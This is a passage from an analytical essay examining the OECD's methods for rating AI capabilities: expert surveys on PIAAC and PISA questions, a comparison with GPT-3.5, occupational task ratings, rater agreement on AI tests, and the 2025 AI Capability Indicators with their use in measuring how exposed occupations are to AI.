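The expertise of the 15 students, who made up 45% of the new group, is harder to judge. Readers probably do not expect a survey of AI experts to include graduate students. But Bolger also notes that long experience may be less useful after a structural change in a field if most of it predates the change. Large language models were such a change, and a student who used them every day in 2022 may have known more about them than a professor who did not. The OECD could have investigated this by reporting the students' ratings separately, but it published only the combined figures.

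### Did a larger group add anything?

The table shows the experts' average confidence that AI could answer the questions. The main PIAAC results, such as the 80% for literacy, are shares of questions that a majority thought AI could solve, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

| Difficulty | 12 core experts | 33 newcomers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% | 5 |
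| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% | 11 |

Staneva concludes that "more experts do not add value to the results", because the core experts and the newcomers gave similar average ratings with a similar spread. Both groups also became less confident in AI as the questions got harder. But the newcomers were less confident at every level, and the gap widened with difficulty. On the hard questions, the core experts thought on average that AI was more likely to succeed than fail, while the newcomers thought the opposite.

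The gap could still be chance. If the spread of expert averages was 16 points in both groups, about the middle of the range for the science and literacy exercises, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

16 × √(1/12 + 1/33) ≈ 5.4 points

The overall difference must lie between 5 and 11 points. If it is 8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 19, so the two groups may have had the same opinion, or the newcomers may have been almost 20 points more pessimistic. The study was too small to establish whether the groups agreed or differed. If the difference was real, it could also have come from the students, the continuous scale or the lack of time with the questions beforehand.

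The similar spread is no argument against a larger group either, because adding raters reduces the error in the average even if they disagree as much as before. With a spread of 16 and independent raters, the standard error would be 4.6 points for 12 people and 2.8 for 33. The newcomers' connections with one another and with the core experts reduce that gain, but this is a fault in how they were recruited, not in large groups generally.

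### Sixteen questions for GPT-3.5

The OECD could compare some of the ratings with a direct measure of AI performance, because its 2023 trial of GPT models on PISA questions included 16 of the science questions that the experts had rated. Staneva uses the results for GPT-3.5, a model released in March 2022, shortly before the survey.

GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly, including all those at Levels 1 and 2. The experts' average confidence was above 50% for 11 of these 12, and 47% for the other. It was also above 50% for two of the four questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, at 55% and 62%. With 50% as the cutoff, the experts' averages therefore matched GPT-3.5's results on 13 of the 16 questions.

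Staneva takes this as evidence that experts can judge the state of the art correctly. But the experts were right on 13 of the 16 questions, only one more than someone who knew nothing about AI would have got by calling every question solvable. Kappa is about 0.45. The experts rated only three questions as likely to be too hard for AI, and GPT-3.5 failed two of them. Three questions picked at random would include at least two that GPT-3.5 failed about 14% of the time. The ratings are consistent with real knowledge of AI, but 16 questions are too few to establish it.

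The comparison is also imperfect because the experts had to imagine a system that developers had prepared for the PISA test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model with no such preparation. Its failures therefore do not prove that the ratings of 55% and 62% were wrong. Its successes may also overstate its ability, because the questions had been public for years and could have been in its training data.

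If anything, the experts were too cautious. Their overall confidence that AI could solve the 20 questions was 61%, while GPT-3.5 solved 75% of the 16 it tried. It made no mistakes on the easy questions, where the core experts' confidence was 78% and the newcomers' was 73%. On this small sample, the core experts were slightly closer to GPT-3.5's actual results, which is a better reason to rely on them than the claim that the two groups agreed.

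### Back to small groups

The OECD's stronger reasons were practical. It wanted to repeat its ratings every two to five years, and each round would mean recruiting again and paying more fees. Baret and colleagues considered giving each person only some of the questions, but this would have required an even larger sample to fill the gaps reliably. Dividing the questions by specialism would not have worked, because many of them needed knowledge of both language and vision. An open call online would have brought in more people without ensuring that they knew the field.

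The team therefore decided to use small groups of familiar experts whenever it needed further ratings, which was reasonable given the cost. But Staneva's claim that the study confirmed the robustness of small groups is too strong, because so many of the newcomers came from the core experts' own circles. A random sample of authors from a large AI conference would have been a fairer test, even with only 33 replies. Baret and colleagues add that keeping even a small group engaged took much more time and money than the team had expected.

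## Job tasks, benchmarks and capability scales, 2022 to 2026

In July 2022, a month after the science survey, the OECD asked 12 computer scientists whether AI and robots could carry out 13 tasks from German and US exams that certify people for six occupations. Staneva gives the examples of a nurse moving a paralysed patient and a product designer creating a new container lid. Ackerman had recommended occupational exams, which are closer to ministries' concerns than reading questions are. But each task requires several abilities at once, and few computer scientists have ever done one.

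Kalamova describes the procedure in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. As with the PIAAC questions, the experts answered a survey and then met online to discuss the results, with two occupational psychologists taking part. They used the same confidence scale as in 2021. Only the final result mattered, so a machine could work quite differently from a person. The OECD no longer specified a budget or a deadline, and allowed "reasonable advance preparation" instead. In a further question, it listed the steps a person would take and asked which of them AI could do independently.

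### Thirteen job tasks, July 2022

The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. It was high for the dental assistants' tasks, which mostly require finding information, and only 19% for giving a customer a perm. Most of the experts thought AI could retrieve technical terms and write grammatically, but fewer than five of the 12 thought it could communicate with patients or place the rods correctly in a customer's hair. These ratings predate ChatGPT, and the experts said in later meetings that it had overcome some of the language and reasoning difficulties they had identified.

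Kalamova reports "full consensus" on nine tasks, four that AI could do and five that it could not. A task qualified if seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer, Yes or No, so up to five could have answered differently. This is slightly stricter than the project's usual majority rule, because people who answered 50% or "Don't know" still count towards the 12. If all 12 had chosen between Yes and No by tossing a coin, at least seven would have agreed on 77% of the tasks, or about ten out of 13. The count of nine therefore doesn't show how far the experts agreed. They did agree more than the coin-toss comparison suggests, since they could also avoid a definite answer, and an average of 10% or 92% requires near-unanimity.

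The four contested tasks were a manicure, an office task, a metalworking task and one for product designers. The description of the product designers' task did not specify the product or explain what to do. This seems to be the task that asked for a 3D solid model in computer-aided design software, where the experts could not tell whether the part was a cup or a car. An expert who imagined a cup was rating a much easier task than one who imagined a car. Some experts also searched the internet for background on unfamiliar jobs, so the experts did not all have the same information.

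Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The manicure, which had a short description, averaged 35%, while the perm, which had a long one, averaged 19%. Kalamova suggests that a short description may hide a task's difficulties, but she points out that a manicure may also be easier and safer than treating someone's hair with chemicals. The OECD could have settled this by giving half the experts a short description and the other half a long description of the same task.

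Even with a full description, the experts again disagreed about whether to imagine a general or a specialised system. A robot that works well in a factory may fail in a home. The OECD also gave no guidance on robot hardware, which was often a bigger obstacle than the software controlling it. The experts worried, too, about errors building up over a long task. If a robot completes each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, it will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. An expert could therefore say, without contradiction, that a robot can do each step but not the whole task.

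### Were the robotics specialists more optimistic?

Individual experts' average confidence across the 13 tasks ranged from 30% for Hernández-Orallo to 73% for Guillaume Avrin, a robotics specialist. The other ten experts averaged between 40% and 60%. Agreement looks much better than in numeracy, partly because of the choice of tasks. An expert who agreed with the majority on all nine "consensus" tasks, and answered only 0% or 100%, would average between 31% and 62% regardless of their answers on the other four.

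Four of the 12 experts specialised in robotics: Avrin, Cohn, Elena Messina and Tadahiro Taniguchi. As a group they were more confident than the other eight. Kalamova warns that there were too few experts to show that their specialism was the reason. Two people could account for much of the difference. If the other ten experts had all averaged 50%, Avrin's and Hernández-Orallo's ratings alone would have put the robotics group 8 points ahead. A random division of the 12 into groups of four and eight would put Avrin in the small group and Hernández-Orallo in the large one 24% of the time.

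The ratings of individual steps are only slightly more informative. The robotics specialists thought AI could do much of the physical work in metalworking and product design, which they may have known more about. Both groups doubted that it could do the physical work of nursing or perming hair. But the specialists tended to give slightly higher ratings overall, so they may just have been more optimistic.

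### McKinsey's scales, September 2022

In the July meeting the experts had seemed to agree about which abilities each task required and how good AI was at them, so the OECD tried having them rate the abilities separately. In September it presented nine of the 13 tasks again, with videos and a revised analysis of each job. For each task it selected the few most relevant of 18 ability categories from a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report on automation. The experts then rated AI's current level and the level a human worker would need for each ability, both on a three-point scale.

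The OECD then calculated the share of abilities in which AI matched or exceeded the human requirement, counting every ability equally. If moving a patient takes five abilities and a robot has all of them except the dexterity to hold the patient safely, it scores 80% even though it cannot do the task. For some tasks, the results moved in a different direction from those of July.

The experts found the scales confusing, and McKinsey's table of levels shows why. The examples for the lowest level of "social and emotional sensing" are object detection, light status and temperature, the same as for the lowest level of ordinary sensory perception. "Web crawl results" illustrate the lowest level of language generation, although finding web pages is retrieval. The highest level is usually "human-like" performance, with no indication of which humans or how good they are. The experts were also unsure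 whether to rate AI's ability in general or only for the task in question, and many answered "Don't know".

The experts advised the OECD to define clear thresholds and give concrete examples. They also recommended at least five levels, because AI often fell between two of the existing three, and advised against using the word "human" in the labels. The OECD later adopted five levels but made full human ability the top of each scale. It stopped trying to rate AI on whole occupational tasks because it concluded that they combined too many abilities.

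### From rating AI to rating its tests

Staneva attributes the project's interest in direct measures to the difficulties with expert judgement. The occupational surveys may have strengthened that interest but cannot have started it, because the OECD had already held meetings on direct measures in July and October 2021, after the criticisms of human tests in Volume 1. Another argument for direct measures was that experts who rate AI rely on published test results, which they can misremember or interpret differently.

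The OECD therefore began commissioning the experts to choose, sort and combine tests of AI. Avrin, Messina and Swen Ribeiro sorted the evaluations run by the French and US national measurement laboratories according to the abilities they tested. Graham combined language benchmarks into one measure linked to human performance. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo worked on how to select good tests.

Their 18 features cover validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to), consistency (whether the measurement is dependable) and fairness (whether the test treats all systems equally). Cohn and Hernández-Orallo recruited four students of AI as raters. All four rated the first 13 tests, but only two rated each of the remaining 23, which saved money. The students first worked alone and later discussed their ratings. Unlike the experts in the PIAAC exercise, they changed some of them.

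*A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) reports how far the raters agreed on the first 23 tests. Each test was rated on 18 features, and the raters were unanimous in 303 of the 414 cases (73%). Pairs were unanimous more often than groups of four (81% against 68%), as expected with fewer people. Any two raters within a group of four agreed about 80% of the time, close to the 81% for pairs, so cutting the number of raters did not noticeably change how well they agreed.

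Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that raters can apply the features "relatively reliably". They do not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would make the result look less impressive. The students were unanimous about the purpose of 22 of the 23 tests, but almost every test had the same purpose, research, so chance agreement is nearly 100% and kappa is about zero.

On whether a test measures a general capability or only performance on a particular task, the students were unanimous for just nine of the 23. The two answers were about equally common, so guessing gives a useful comparison. Four people tossing coins all get the same result one time in eight, and two people do so half the time:

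13 × 1/8 + 10 × 1/2 ≈ 6.6 tests

Nine is not much better. A project to measure AI's capabilities needs this feature more than any other, and Hernández-Orallo had insisted on this distinction in Volume 1. The tests are part of the difficulty, because their designers often don't explain clearly what they are trying to measure.

About a third of the 36 tests in the full sample measured other skills along with the intended one. Only one test measured how well AI worked with people, and only one covered social and emotional skills. Direct measures therefore could not replace the experts in every area.

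### Nine scales and their authors

The OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators are nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in the scale's area. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings, which date from November 2024.

| Scale | AI's level, November 2024 | Main evidence or leading example |
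|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task; GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs and logic solvers |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks for language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how language models work |
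| Vision | 3 | 120 computer vision applications |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The OECD credits 32 experts with writing the accompanying technical report and another 25 with reviewing it, although the OECD acknowledgements name 33 people as developers of the scales. Five of them had rated PIAAC questions: Cohn, Forbus, Graesser, Graham and Hernández-Orallo. Among the reviewers and advisers, Davis, Witbrock and Chandra Bhagavatula had also rated PIAAC questions, and Avrin and Taniguchi had rated the job tasks.

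The experts divided the work by subject, so fewer than 30 people considered each rating. Fourteen wrote the social interaction scale, two wrote the problem-solving scale, and Christian Lebiere alone wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Some scales therefore had far fewer authors than the earlier surveys had raters.

Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen wrote the metacognition scale, which covers a system's ability to judge what it knows. They estimated how much of this ability each benchmark question required and compared those estimates with language models' answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea much more widely, rating the demands of tasks instead of guessing whether AI can do them. Its authors include Hernández-Orallo, Chen, Kyllonen and Cheke, as well as Lexin Zhou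 and Yael Moros-Daval, two of the four students who rated the AI tests.

### How vision got a 3

Robert Fisher, Cohn and Christopher Lochhead wrote the vision scale. The OECD reports that they took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, concentrating on ones that worked fairly reliably, and placed each on the scale. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none were at level 5.

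They also identified 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion. They judged each ability's level from their own literature review, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's answers. A third of the abilities were at level 2, and a few were at level 4 or below level 1. ChatGPT is a doubtful third source because it was trained on much of the same computer vision literature that the authors reviewed.

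Vision got a 3 because the OECD looks for the highest level at which AI performs robustly. On the same evidence, the typical application would have got a 2 and the best ones a 4. The rating therefore depended heavily on that rule and on the experts' opinion that the few systems with level 4 abilities were not reliable enough. That opinion may well have been right, but the direct measures alone did not determine the rating.

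The rule is not entirely clear. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, but the overview requires only "most aspects". This matters for language, where the experts placed the best models on the border between levels 2 and 3. The models made things up, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along, but they met most of the other requirements and got a 3. They would have got a 2 if they had needed to meet every requirement.

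The rating for problem solving has a different weakness, because it combines systems that cannot do each other's work. Planning programs were superhuman at well-defined problems such as logistics. Language models could handle problems described in ordinary words, which is a level 3 skill, but they were unreliable and often solved only level 1 problems. The OECD's rating of 2 describes the state of the art in general, and no single program had to reach that level. Hernández-Orallo had objected in Volume 1 to statements about "AI" that combine the abilities of separate systems.

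### What the reviewers changed and what stayed open

The review took place in late 2024. Some reviewers assessed the whole framework and others a single scale in their own field. After the review, the OECD acknowledged as limitations overlapping abilities, gaps in coverage and inconsistent comparisons with people. On the creativity scale, for instance, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators, while level 5 on the vision scale corresponds to ordinary human eyesight. The OECD technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which was left out of the beta release.

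The published accounts of the method and ratings give no figure for agreement between the experts, such as a kappa, a spread or a count of votes. They are less transparent than the earlier PIAAC study, which showed how each expert had voted. The OECD admits that many researchers may disagree with its ratings. One disagreement among the experts is visible in the scales. AI's tendency to make things up disappears only at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the ability to critically evaluate one's own knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD says this reflects different views of how hard the problem is to fix.

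It also explains that every rating is a 2 or a 3 because of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained difficult at levels 4 and 5. A 3 therefore does not mean that AI was three-fifths of the way to human ability, and equal ratings for language and vision do not mean that AI was equally close to human ability in both.

### Out-of-date ratings and exposed occupations

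The ratings were already becoming outdated when they were published, because they rest on models such as GPT-4o and a preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, and stronger reasoning models appeared within months. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. It does not seem to have published revised ratings since, although AI has improved considerably, especially at reasoning, where its weakness had lowered the language and problem-solving scores.

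The OECD (2026) has used the indicators to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains that the measure compares AI's level with the level an occupation requires in each of the nine areas. The smaller the gap, the more exposed the occupation. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. The OECD does not present this as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what employers choose to do.

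The method is close to that of the September 2022 survey, with better descriptions of the levels. Each rating also has a great deal of influence, because the same nine ratings apply to every occupation. If language had been rated 2 instead of a borderline 3, AI would be one level further from the language requirements of every job. If the measure still uses the levels of November 2024, it makes many occupations look less exposed than they now are.
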